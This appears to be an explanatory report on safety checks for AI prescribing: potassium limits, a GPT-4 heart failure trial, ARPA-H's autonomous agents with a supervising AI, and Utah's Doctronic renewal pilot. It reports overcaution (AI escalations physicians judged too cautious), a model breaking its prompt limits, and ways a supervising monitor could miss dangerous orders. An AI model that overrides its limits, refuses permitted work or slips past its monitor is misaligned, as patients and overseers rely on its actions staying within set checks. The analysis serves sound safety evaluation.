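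The gate consists of about 150 lines of instructions that the model itself has to follow, so it is also not a true external check. Still, a fixed rule that scanned text for drug names would have the same problem of scope. Attaching the rule to the order avoids most of that problem. A prescription for spironolactone always triggers the rule, but a talk about the drug doesn't, because it produces no order.

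### Where the check gets its facts

Suppose a language model reviews a patient on spironolactone whose latest potassium result is 6.2 mmol/L. A doctor's note from last week reads "K 4.8, continue". The model takes the figure from the note and proposes another month's supply, listing the potassium as 4.8. An external check with a limit of 6.0 applies its rule correctly but lets the order through because the model gave it the wrong potassium level.

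Abdullah and colleagues identify this step, in which software turns text into facts, as a frequent point of failure. The abbreviation "ASA" can mean aspirin or a score that anaesthetists use for a patient's fitness. "The patient denies use of metformin", a diabetes drug, can become a record that the patient takes it. In their tests, misreading negations at a rate of 10 per cent reduced the safety score by 4.4 points, more than linking the same share of terms to the wrong concept at random. The checker then applies its rules to an incorrect record and cannot detect the mistake.

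For facts that the hospital already stores in coded form, the remedy is to bypass the model:

```
WHEN the model proposes an order for spironolactone:
    READ the drug and dose from the order itself
    READ potassium, its unit and its date from the laboratory database
    IGNORE any potassium value supplied by the model
    run the spironolactone rule on these facts
    IF the rule cannot run: CALL a clinician
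```

*Medi-Gemma* (Quadri, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a wound-care system that does part of this. When a clinician asks about a patient, ordinary code finds the patient's latest visit in the record and inserts its measurements into the model's prompt, with an instruction to prefer them to older notes. A keyword filter then scans the answer for banned phrases. The lookup should prevent the model from mistaking an old measurement for a new one, but Quadri and colleagues report no error rates, so it is hard to say how well the system works.

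Ordinary code can also corrupt a fact. Their design replaces missing numbers with 0.0 so that the dashboard can display them, which could make a wound that nobody measured look healed. The same choice would be dangerous with potassium, because a missing result would become 0.0 mmol/L and pass every upper-limit check. A plausibility test would catch the zero, but the code should keep missing values marked as missing.

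Some facts, such as recent vomiting, appear only in notes, so a language model may have to extract them. One reasonable arrangement is to let these facts make the check stricter but never more lenient. If the model finds vomiting in a note, the check can ask for a potassium test. If it finds a comment that a potassium reading of 6.2 came from a damaged sample, the check should ask for a new sample and keep the order on hold. A misreading then usually leads to an extra blood test or a delay, and cannot by itself release a dangerous order.

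### What each placement can guarantee

Training a language model on examples or penalties cannot guarantee that it will never propose spironolactone at a potassium of 6.2. Testers can estimate how often it happens, but if they see no failures in 500 cases, the true rate could still be about one in 170. At that rate, a hospital with thousands of orders a week would see many dangerous proposals. Researchers can prove that some learned treatment policies stay within set limits, but the proofs depend on assumptions about the data and the patient.

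An external check can provide a narrow guarantee. It blocks any order for spironolactone when the patient's potassium is above 6.0 mmol/L, unless a clinician approves the order. This holds only if the laboratory value is correct and current, the rule contains the right limit, and the software cannot place orders without going through the check. The guarantee does not cover dangers outside the rule, such as failing kidneys in a patient whose potassium is normal today.

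Letting the model retry after a refusal can weaken the check. Suppose a rule checker misses one in ten unsafe answers, and the model keeps producing unsafe ones. Over a first attempt and three retries, the chance that an unsafe answer gets through is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. This example is pessimistic, because a model that is told what was wrong will often correct it. But for an action that could kill, the system should pass the case to a clinician after the first refusal, or at least show the clinician the earlier attempts.

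Training can reduce the number of bad proposals, and an external check can stop those that remain. Abdullah and colleagues recommend combining the two for high-risk care. To save time, they suggest a small learned filter that screens every answer and sends only the doubtful ones to the full rule engine. This makes sense when the full check is a slow search through a large knowledge graph. A potassium limit should be checked on every order without the filter, because comparing two numbers takes almost no time and an unsafe order that the filter missed would never reach the rule.

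## Heart failure agents that adjust potassium-raising drugs

Heart failure drugs help most at doses that doctors reach in small steps over weeks or months, with blood tests along the way. Many patients never reach those doses because clinics have too few appointments. Two recent projects use language models to speed up the dose increases. In a British trial, a cardiologist approved every change the software proposed. A US government programme calls for agents that can make some changes without anyone's approval, so a limit on potassium would have to work when nobody is checking.

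### Clinic visits without a clinician

Navarese, Leader and colleagues (2026) describe ASSIST-HF SIRIO, a pilot trial at the Lister Hospital in Stevenage, north of London, in *Design and Architecture of a Generative-AI-Supported, Nonphysician-Delivered Model for GDMT Optimization*. GDMT, or guideline-directed medical therapy, means the standard heart failure drugs. They randomly assigned 60 patients, newly diagnosed in hospital with heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, to two groups for 12 weeks. One group saw doctors or specialist nurses as usual. The other had a visit every two weeks, in person or by phone, with a research administrator who had no medical or nursing qualification.

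The administrator asked scripted questions about symptoms. The answers went into a web page along with the patient's blood pressure, heart rate, weight, current drugs and latest blood results. Software then searched a collection of heart failure guidelines for passages relevant to the patient and added them to the instructions for GPT-4. Developers use this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, to make a model rely on chosen documents rather than on what it learned in training.

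GPT-4 recommended whether to start, raise or postpone each class of drug, and had to justify each change from the guidelines. A cardiologist who was not in the room and did not speak to the patient then accepted, changed or rejected the advice and issued any prescription. This put a hard stop on every recommendation until the cardiologist agreed.

After 12 weeks, patients in the software group were on better doses in every class of drug. They also had fewer hospital admissions for heart failure and lower levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. The design paper gives the direction of these differences but not their size. Each group had only about 30 patients, so a few more or fewer admissions could change the comparison, and Navarese and colleagues treated all their p-values as exploratory.

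The improvement may also have little to do with GPT-4. In a critical letter, *Generative AI-Powered Virtual Assistant for Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy Optimization*, Bareeqa and Humayun (2026) point out that the software group had more frequent visits and blood tests than the usual-care group. To isolate the model's effect, the trial would have needed a third group that saw clinicians equally often. In a *Reply* (2026), Navarese, Leader, Koolaji and colleagues answer that frequent contact was a deliberate part of the design and that the trial tested the whole arrangement.

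That is a fair defence of the trial, but it doesn't show that the model contributed anything. The same administrators might have done as well with a printed dosing chart. Similarly, the systematic review *Digital and algorithmic strategies for guideline-directed medical therapy initiation and up-titration* concludes that digital tools appear to improve heart failure treatment mainly within structured pathways where someone reassesses the patient repeatedly.

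### Potassium limits in the prompt

Cardiologists wrote the trial's safety limits into GPT-4's prompt, instructing it not to start certain drugs or raise their doses if the patient had hyperkalaemia, or if heart rate, blood pressure or kidney function was below a set level. The software also had a list of red flags, including high potassium, a marked fall in kidney function, fainting, chest pain and breathlessness at rest. If it detected one, it was supposed to withhold any dose increase and recommend escalation to a clinician.

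Navarese and colleagues call the limits in the prompt "hard constraints", but a language model can break its instructions, as the model in the NHS study did with the two ramipril tablets. The design paper does not make clear whether separate code enforced the red flags or GPT-4 applied them. If GPT-4 applied them, the cardiologist was the only check outside the model.

Before the trial, the team tested the software on hundreds of anonymised cases. A cardiologist reviewed each recommendation, and the team could revise the prompt, the search filters or the thresholds when the model got one wrong. They repeated this until the senior cardiologists considered the software consistently safe. Bareeqa and Humayun object that the team published no accuracy figures from this stage. The *Reply* describes the process again but gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often the model broke a potassium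 limit before the first patient enrolled.

During the trial, the cardiologist agreed with all the recommendations in the early phase and with 93.4 per cent at the end of treatment. According to the *Reply*, the few disagreements were mostly about excessive caution, for example when potassium was borderline. The visible drawback of the limits was therefore that some patients would have waited for a dose increase that the cardiologist considered safe. Most models in MedPIC-Bench, the test with paired cases, were also too cautious.

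The agreement figures may flatter the software, because the cardiologist, like the clinician in the NHS study, saw the recommendation before making a decision.

### What 30 patients can show

If nobody reviews the model's recommendations, every one has to stay within the set limits. Thirty patients with six visits each would produce about 180 recommendations. Even if none of them broke a limit, the true rate of violations could be as high as one in 60, at 95 per cent confidence.

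The uncertainty about potassium is much greater, because only patients with high potassium test that limit. Even if there were ten such visits and the model held back each time, it could still fail in about one such case in four.

The trial's exclusion criteria probably made these cases rarer. The researchers excluded anyone with stage 4 or 5 kidney disease (a filtration rate below 30 mL/min), for whom the 2021 European guideline recommends halving or stopping spironolactone. They turned away three of the 75 people screened for this reason. They also excluded people with dementia or severe other illnesses, who may find it harder to report symptoms or take their tablets as agreed. Staff aimed to get a blood test one or two days before each visit, so the model rarely had to rely on an old result.

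The trial also provides little evidence about later versions of the software. The tested version used GPT-4 and the 2021 European guideline with its 2023 update, both now out of date. A hospital that changed the model or the guideline text would have to test the limits again. The *Reply* states that the trial did not assess autonomous AI.

### Removing the cardiologist's approval

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds medical research for the US government, wants to develop the autonomous version. It opened a programme for this, ADVOCATE, in January 2026. On 9 September it announced the selected teams and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year, out of a total of $62.7 million. ARPA-H aims to produce the first heart failure agent of its kind authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States.

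ARPA-H's 2026 call for bids, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)*, describes an agent that a doctor would prescribe to a patient. The agent would talk to the patient, read medical records and wearable data, and change existing prescriptions by itself. A second agent would supervise it and, the document says, should help move past "the current paradigm where providers need to review and approve model outputs".

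The reason for the plan is a shortage of specialists. Atman Health (2026), one of the selected companies, cites an analysis in which 1,454 of the 3,143 US counties had no practising cardiologist. An agent that needs a cardiologist's approval for every dose would help less in those counties, although a cardiologist elsewhere could approve changes remotely, as in Stevenage. TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program* notes that the plan comes as experts stress the importance of human oversight.

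Under ADVOCATE, ARPA-H asks the participating health systems to require human approval in high-risk situations, which they help to define. A hospital could therefore put a hard stop on spironolactone increases when a patient's potassium is above a chosen level, and let the agent handle other decisions.

### Three designs for the agent

ARPA-H chose three companies to build competing agents. Their designs are known mainly from short announcements, which describe plans and contain no test results.

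Atman Health uses a language model to interpret records and talk to patients by phone and chat, but it uses a ruleset, which it calls a deterministic engine, to choose drugs and doses. Atman Health says the engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria, 9,600 pairings of a drug with a reason for using it, and 6,900 titration profiles, which set out how to adjust a dose. These counts don't measure how accurate the ruleset is.

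The engine checks whether a drug is unsuitable for the patient before proposing it, and records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation. Rahul Deo, Atman's chief medical officer, says one reason for this design is that a single wrong adjustment can send a patient to the emergency department with high potassium. Somebody also has to keep the criteria for these checks up to date as guidelines change.

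Updoc's language model can propose treatment, but according to ARPA-H, a rules system outside the model, built by clinicians, checks every proposed action against approved protocols before the software carries it out. Pennic (2026), in *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*, reports that Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA are supporting the project, and that Updoc already has FDA clearance for software that adjusts insulin doses within the terms of a prescription. Adjusting heart failure treatment is harder than adjusting insulin because several drugs affect potassium, kidney function and blood pressure at once.

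Tempus AI puts more emphasis on monitoring. It plans to follow patients continuously through their medical records and home heart-rate monitors, with an agent that manages symptoms, drugs, exercise and appointments. ARPA-H says the system will analyse a patient's condition more deeply when it detects a meaningful change. Neither Tempus nor ARPA-H mentions fixed dose limits in its announcement, though Tempus may well add some.

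An agent could monitor a patient continuously and still miss a rise in potassium since the last blood test. The wearable data that ARPA-H lists for the programme include heart rate, blood pressure, weight, glucose and heart tracings, but not potassium. A heart tracing can show signs of severe hyperkalaemia, but it can also look normal when potassium is dangerously high.

In Atman's and Updoc's designs, a wrong instruction to the patient could also bypass the rules. For example, the engine might keep spironolactone at 25 mg while the language model mistakenly tells the patient over the phone to take 50 mg. The prescription would still be correct, but the patient could take two tablets from the box at home. The announcements do not make clear whether anything checks what the model tells patients as well as what it orders.

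### An agent that supervises the agent

The supervisor in ADVOCATE is meant to do more than a potassium rule does. ARPA-H wants it to read both the patient's messages and the heart agent's answers, estimate the risk and the uncertainty, and decide whether an action can go ahead or needs a clinician. It should also consider the risk of doing nothing. A hard stop can't consider that risk, which matters because most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in medical advice were omissions.

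If the heart agent's reasoning gets worse overall, the supervisor should trigger what the document calls a "hard-stop analysis" and put the agent into a safe mode, which would restrict the whole agent, not just one order.

Stanford University is building the supervisor. ARPA-H describes three stages, each needing more computing power than the last:

- an outlier filter, which looks for unusual cases
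- a rule-based screen
- an auditing agent, which researches the case in depth and gives a reason for its verdict on each claim

Each stage could make up for a weakness in another. The filter can catch an extreme dose that no rule covers, and the rules can catch dangerous habits that the filter classes as normal. The auditing agent could take account of a nurse's note about diarrhoea, which the rules might be unable to process.

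The supervisor that audits the heart agent would also be a model, so both could make the same mistake. If both take an old potassium value of 4.8 mmol/L from a doctor's note, the supervisor will confirm the heart agent's error. ARPA-H requires the two to be technically independent, partly to stop the supervisor from simply agreeing. That reduces the risk, but models from different developers may still have been trained on much of the same text.

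The document also proposes that both agents learn from clinicians' feedback. This could improve them, but if tired doctors' dismissals count as feedback, the supervisor could fail in the same way as the alert filters trained on overrides.

### One request at potassium 5.3

An invented example shows how the designs might differ. A man with heart failure takes 25 mg of spironolactone a day and still gets breathless on the stairs. His potassium this morning was 5.3 mmol/L, from an undamaged sample, and his kidney function is only slightly reduced. A person or a program requests an increase to 50 mg. His potassium is above the level at which the 2021 European guideline advises caution about starting the drug, but below the level at which it recommends halving the dose, so cardiologists might disagree about whether to raise it.

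In the Stevenage trial, the administrator would have entered the potassium level of 5.3, and GPT-4 would probably have advised waiting. The cardiologist could still have raised the dose. GPT-4 and the cardiologist sometimes disagreed in borderline cases like this.

In Atman's design, the language model would pass the facts to the engine. The engine would block the dose increase if the titration profile set the potassium limit at 5.0, but allow it if the limit were 5.5 and no other criterion prevented it. Whether the decision suits this man therefore depends on a limit that somebody chose months earlier.

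In Updoc's design, the model would propose 50 mg and the rules would compare the proposal with the protocol. With the same limit, the result would be the same as in Atman's. Now suppose the man also mentions that he has had diarrhoea since yesterday. Atman's engine could take this into account only if someone had written a criterion for it. Updoc's model might take it into account without one and not propose an increase. It might also fail to account for the diarrhoea and propose an increase, which the rules would allow if the protocol covered only potassium and kidney function.

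Tempus's agent might notice a change in a patient's heart rate and suggest more treatment before he asked. Without a fixed limit, the model would rely on its own judgement at a potassium level of 5.3, and its answer might change if he described his symptoms differently.

Stanford's supervisor could review the proposed increase. Going from 25 to 50 mg is an ordinary step, so the outlier filter might not flag it. A rule with a potassium limit of 5.0 would catch it, and the auditing agent might also flag the rise in potassium since last month. But ARPA-H calls the pipeline "compute-escalating", which suggests that some cases will never reach the later stages. If the filter can clear an order by itself, this one could go ahead without the potassium of 5.3 being checked against a limit.

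A hospital can avoid that problem by running a short rule of its own before the supervisor:

```
WHEN the agent proposes a higher dose of spironolactone:
    READ the latest potassium from the laboratory database
    IF it is missing or too old: REQUEST a test and WAIT
    IF it is above 5.5: BLOCK the increase and CALL a clinician
    IF it is above 5.0: ASK a clinician before changing the dose
    OTHERWISE: SEND the proposal to the supervisor
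```

The man with a potassium of 5.3 would stay on 25 mg until a clinician replied. A short wait should do him little harm, because his current treatment continues. If nobody answered for a month, the rule would cause the delay that ADVOCATE is supposed to prevent, so the hospital would also need a deadline for replies.

### What a 3 per cent error rate allows

ARPA-H sets targets for two rounds of testing. The results help it decide which teams continue after 12 months and again after 24.

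| Target | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| **Heart failure agent** | | |
| Appropriate actions, including prescriptions | above 85% | above 95% |
| Appropriate triage | above 85% | above 95% |
| Serious errors | below 5% | below 3% |
| **Supervisor** | | |
| Judging the agent's accuracy | above 85% | above 95% |
| Recognising good treatment advice | above 85% | above 95% |
| Judging urgency and the risk of an action | above 90% | above 97% |
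| Judging whether the right staff member gets a task | above 90% | above 97% |
| Response time | under 3 seconds | under 1 second |

The target table does not define a serious error or specify whether the rate applies to actions, conversations or patients. The unit greatly affects how many errors are allowed. If the rate applies to dosing decisions and an agent makes six for each of 1,000 patients, the agent could make almost 180 serious errors in 6,000 decisions and still meet the second target.

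An agent can also have a low average error rate and still fail every time in one uncommon situation. About 2.6 per cent of patients with chronic heart failure have a potassium above 5.5, according to the Novartis-sponsored training course. If the same share of the 6,000 decisions involved such patients, there would be 156 of these decisions. An agent could wrongly raise spironolactone in all 156, make no other serious error, and pass with a serious error rate of 2.6 per cent. A hard stop at 5.5 would block all of these increases, as long as the software had the right potassium values.

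The supervisor might catch most of these errors. If it detected 97 per cent of 180 serious errors, it would miss about five. If it also wrongly stopped 3 per cent of the safe decisions, it would send clinicians about 350 cases in all, half of them real errors. That would be a far better ratio than in the hospital alert systems where doctors dismiss nine warnings in ten.

A supervisor could meet a 97 per cent accuracy target without catching any dangerous actions. If 2.6 per cent of actions are serious errors, a supervisor that approves everything is right 97.4 per cent of the time. Testers can avoid this problem by including many dangerous cases and reporting sensitivity and specificity separately. For instance, they could give each agent 1,000 invented patients with potassium between 5.5 and 7.0 and count how often it proposes a dose increase.

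The percentage targets are still useful, partly because they cover failures that a potassium limit can't detect, such as telling a patient with worsening breathlessness to wait until Monday. They are conditions for continuing in the programme, and the FDA will make its own decision about patients. Doctors make serious errors too, and the agent must also show that it is no worse than cardiologists at diagnosis, treatment and reasoning. But a failure rate of almost 3 per cent would be too high for an action that comparing two numbers could prevent.

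### Tests still to come

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will run the independent tests. ARPA-H schedules the first, with artificial patients, for nine months into the programme, or about June 2027 counting from the September announcement. In the second, at month 21 (about June 2028), people will use the agents and the testers will compare the results with those of cardiologists. ARPA-H also asks the testers to use unusual cases to find the agents' limits, and patients with rapidly changing potassium would be an obvious choice.

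In the final 15 months, health systems will randomly assign patients with heart failure or a previous heart attack to an agent or to usual care. They will count hospital admissions, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events. This should provide much better evidence than the Stevenage trial, because the agents will be able to act more independently and the trial will include far more than 60 patients. To learn about potassium, the researchers would also need to report how often levels passed 5.5 and 6.0, and how often the agent's limits blocked treatment that a cardiologist would have given.

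Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, plans to deploy the agents across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics. Some deployments will run in shadow mode, in which the software makes recommendations but nobody acts on them. Kaiser could check every dose proposed in this mode against a potassium rule and count the breaches without giving any patient those doses. DCRI, Duke University's clinical research institute, leads a second group with five health systems. Manesh Patel, its technical lead, says that AI is already changing medicine "with great promise but little proof".

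The companies are already preparing for FDA review. On 10 November 2026, Atman Health (2026) announced an advisory board that includes Robert Califf, a cardiologist who has twice led the agency. Atman aims to apply within the programme's first 24 months through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the market. Califf says such a system needs rigorous evidence, reasoning that clinicians can inspect, and monitoring after it enters use. Atman's written rules should make the reasoning easier to inspect, but only trials can show whether patients do better with its agent.

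## Utah's automated prescription renewals

The heart failure agents are still in development, but since January 2026 patients in Utah have been able to ask an AI system to renew their prescriptions. Normally only licensed clinicians may prescribe, but the state waived that requirement so that Doctronic, a health technology company, could test its system on drugs that people take for years. A fixed list sets which drugs the AI may renew, and the AI judges whether a patient should keep taking one. Spironolactone is on the list, and the state's agreement with Doctronic does not require a recent potassium result to renew it.

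### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft. A patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose from the picture and compares them with pharmacy records in the Surescripts network.

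The AI then asks what the drug is for, whether it works and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and new illnesses, and whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests. If it finds the renewal suitable, the prescription can go to a pharmacy, marked as AI-generated. Otherwise a physician takes over. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

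| Fixed by rule | Left to the AI |
|---|---|
| Only listed drugs, and no controlled substances | Reading the label and the patient's answers |
| Renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days, with no new drugs or dose changes | Judging whether a symptom or new illness matters |
| A newer prescription in the pharmacy records goes to a physician | Judging whether a case is complex enough to escalate |
| A physician checks every renewal for the first 250 patients | Judging whether the drug still suits the patient |

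The division is unclear in places. The agreement provides for escalation when a case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but it does not list them. It also does not specify whether a ruleset or a model checks for drug interactions.

Some press accounts describe stricter limits than the agreement contains. IT Brief UK reports that the pilot excludes pain management drugs and that the initial physician review applies to each category of medicine. Under the agreement, the review covers the first 250 patients in total, whatever medicine they take. The agreement's drug list contains no opioids, injectable diabetes drugs or ADHD stimulants, but it includes ibuprofen, naproxen and seven other anti-inflammatory painkillers.

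### Potassium drugs on the list

The signed list has 192 entries, and many of them affect potassium or the kidneys.

| Effect | Entries on the list |
|---|---|
| Raise potassium | Spironolactone; triamterene (in a combination tablet); 13 entries containing an ACE inhibitor or a related drug such as losartan; a contraceptive containing drospirenone |
| Can harm the kidneys and raise potassium | Nine anti-inflammatory painkillers |
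| Lower potassium | Furosemide, torsemide, hydrochlorothiazide, chlorthalidone |

This is hard to reconcile with the official description of the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May that the list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, and Medical Economics (2026) reported the same in January. But European and British guidelines recommend regular potassium tests for everyone on spironolactone.

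Under the agreement, the AI has to ask whether the patient has had the appropriate tests, but nobody has to provide the results. Suppose a 71-year-old woman has taken spironolactone and lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, for two years. Her kidney function has slowly declined and her potassium is now 5.9 mmol/L, a high level that often causes no symptoms. She tells the AI that she feels well, has no side effects and had a blood test "not long ago", meaning last winter. The label on her medication matches the pharmacy record. All her answers are honest, and the AI could reasonably recommend another 90 days of both drugs.

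A physician who saw only the same answers might also approve the renewals. Someone has to require a potassium result to catch the problem.

### What a permitted list can do

A permitted list blocks any drug that is not on it, whereas a forbidden list allows it. The difference matters most for drugs that nobody considered when the list was written. A permitted list keeps out a new drug, for example, until someone has reviewed it. Gaps in a permitted list are also easier to notice, because the patient sees a refusal, whereas a drug missing from a forbidden list goes through without any warning.

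A permitted list also blocks some safe requests. Utah's list includes spironolactone but not eplerenone, a closely related drug, so patients on eplerenone have to renew it elsewhere. This is tolerable for routine renewals because the patient can still go to a doctor. In an emergency department, blocking a safe request could be fatal, for example if the list left out a rarely used antidote.

The list excludes some of the most dangerous drugs, including warfarin, digoxin, lithium and methotrexate, so the AI should not renew them however a patient words their answers. But the list contains only drug names, so it does not show when a permitted drug has become dangerous for a particular patient. The woman's lisinopril is still on the list even though her kidneys are no longer healthy.

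Permitted drugs can also be dangerous together. Lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide and ibuprofen are all on the list, but taking all three can cause sudden kidney failure, especially in someone who is dehydrated. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many patients come straight back for a second or third prescription, and that the system checks for interactions at every renewal. That should help with prescribed drugs, but the check covers over-the-counter ibuprofen only if the patient mentions it.

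A shorter list of milder drugs requires less judgement. In October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began a Utah pilot in which an AI writes first prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the AI can choose from only eight drugs, all applied to the skin. Starting a drug is usually riskier than renewing one, but the likely side effects here are redness, dryness and peeling. Some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy, so prescribing even from this list requires at least one question about the patient.

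### Adding conditions to the list

A list entry can carry a condition, such as a recent blood test. In the May memo, after criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed several:

| Drug | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding before each refill; require current laboratory values and regular physician visits |
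| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | Physician visit at day 60, then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Basic blood panel within 30 days of the first refill; physician visit at day 90 |

The blood panel for chlorthalidone includes potassium, which the drug can lower. The memo proposes no similar panel for spironolactone or ACE inhibitors, which can raise potassium, and there is no obvious medical reason for the difference. The proposals closely match earlier complaints from the boards' members about diuretics, clot-preventing drugs, steroids and flecainide. HealthDay reports, without naming the drugs, that the state has since dropped two from the list.

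The same memo discusses whether the AI should need access to the patient's medical record, which would often include blood results. One option was a hard stop, with no renewal unless Doctronic could retrieve the record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. The Office preferred something closer to a soft stop. Doctronic would recommend sharing the record or booking the appointment, but a patient who declined both could still get the renewal after giving a reason.

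One argument for the softer option is that a strict requirement would exclude people with no regular doctor, who may have the most to gain. The memo cites an estimate that this group makes up 22.1 per cent of Utah adults. The Office's other main argument, that the list already excludes the drugs for which a full record matters most, is weaker because spironolactone is still on the list.

The Office could attach the requirement to particular drugs, which would avoid both shutting these patients out and renewing their prescriptions blindly. Someone renewing an allergy tablet would need no record, while someone renewing spironolactone would need recent potassium and creatinine results. A spironolactone patient without those results could get a short-term supply while waiting for the test.

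### The case for easier renewals

Patients who run out of tablets may stop treatment. The memo cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and to $100–300 billion in avoidable spending. Doctronic points out in its proposal to the state that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. An online renewal can take minutes, while a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment.

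The pilot could prevent only some of those deaths. Patients also miss doses because they forget, feel well or dislike the side effects. Pavelle attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to "friction", in which he includes being unable to afford the drug.

The state's better argument is that requiring full records from the AI would hold it to a higher standard than several existing services. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve a queue of refill requests with little review of recent tests. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for people they have never met.

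The Office concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Missing records also matter most in long-term disease, because the decision depends on what has changed since the last visit. Careless renewal of spironolactone by people is a reason to require the blood test whoever handles the renewal, and software can enforce that requirement more consistently than a busy clinic can.

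### The doctors' objections

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, discussed it with the board at a meeting in March 2026. On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued in its letter that each refill requires a new review of doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep getting refills without this review may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

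The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed and replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the worry about patients in the first phase, but not whether the physician should later stop reviewing every renewal, which is the purpose of the pilot. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that his office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

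The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, opposes moving to autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety. It warns that physicians may trust the AI's recommendation too readily, as the nurse in San Francisco trusted the barcode scan. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic's system, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril.

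John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, accepts AI that helps doctors but objects to AI practising medicine alone. When the acne pilot began, he said that such an AI would have to meet very high standards, "and I don't think they can meet that burden".

Responsibility for mistakes is also unsettled. The waiver protects clinicians from state discipline when they only lend their name to an AI renewal and have no contact with the patient. It leaves patients' right to sue intact, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice. The Office proposed deleting that clause and lifting a cap on damages that could be as low as $200.

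### Where the 99.2 per cent comes from

Doctronic's proposal cites a study in which the company's AI and human clinicians agreed on treatment in 99.2 per cent of cases. The study, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, compared the AI with board-certified clinicians on 500 remote urgent care appointments. Pavelle and his fellow chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, are among its eight authors.

The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 405 of the 500 cases (81 per cent), and their treatment plans agreed in 496. So in at least 91 cases, the diagnoses differed but the treatment plans were compatible. That is plausible in urgent care, where a cold and a mild viral throat infection both call for rest and fluids, but it made high agreement on treatment fairly easy to reach.

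Renewals differ from urgent care, where the patient describes a new complaint and the clinician works out what is wrong. A patient renewing spironolactone usually feels fine, and the danger may be visible only in a blood result. The study did not assess whether the AI detects an overdue test or a long-standing drug that no longer suits the patient. An AI that handles sore throats very well could still renew spironolactone for a patient with a potassium of 5.9.

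### The first five months of renewals

The state published its own, more relevant figures in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI escalated the remaining 28 per cent of cases. Physicians considered 69 per cent of these escalations appropriate and 31 per cent too cautious.

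Those percentages translate into roughly the following numbers for every 100 requests, if "too cautious" means that the physician would have renewed the drug:

| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more information |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 66 | 6 |
| AI escalated | 9 | 19 |

The AI and the first physician therefore agreed in about 85 cases out of 100. A program that approved everything would have agreed in about 75, so sensitivity, the share of cases needing more information that the AI escalated, is more informative. The AI had escalated 19 of the roughly 25 cases in which physicians wanted more information, or about three-quarters.

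A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had disagreed with a renewal, and usually agreed with the AI. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it raises agreement from 91 to 97 per cent, and the AI's sensitivity to about 90 per cent. But this second review could only improve the AI's score. Fierce Healthcare's account doesn't mention a second review of the renewals the first physician had accepted, some of which another doctor might have questioned.

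The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have known to ask either. The sample was also small. The state has started an independent review, which could address some of these limitations if its reviewers obtain records and blood results that the AI did not have.

False escalations seem to have done little harm. According to the state's data sheet, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), patients got a remote appointment with a human when the AI did not recommend their renewal. The Office wrote that excess caution was "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save some appointments but could also let through more of the cases where physicians wanted a test.

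About three months after the launch, the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. It also said that outside security testers had found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, which the state considered unlikely to harm ordinary users. The lack of serious incidents is reassuring, but it is limited evidence of safety because physicians were checking every renewal and kidney damage can take months to show. Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase was seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be about one in 80.

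### Who checks the renewals now

Physicians were still approving every renewal in October, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), although headlines have suggested that the AI already works alone. In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that Utah had let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor.

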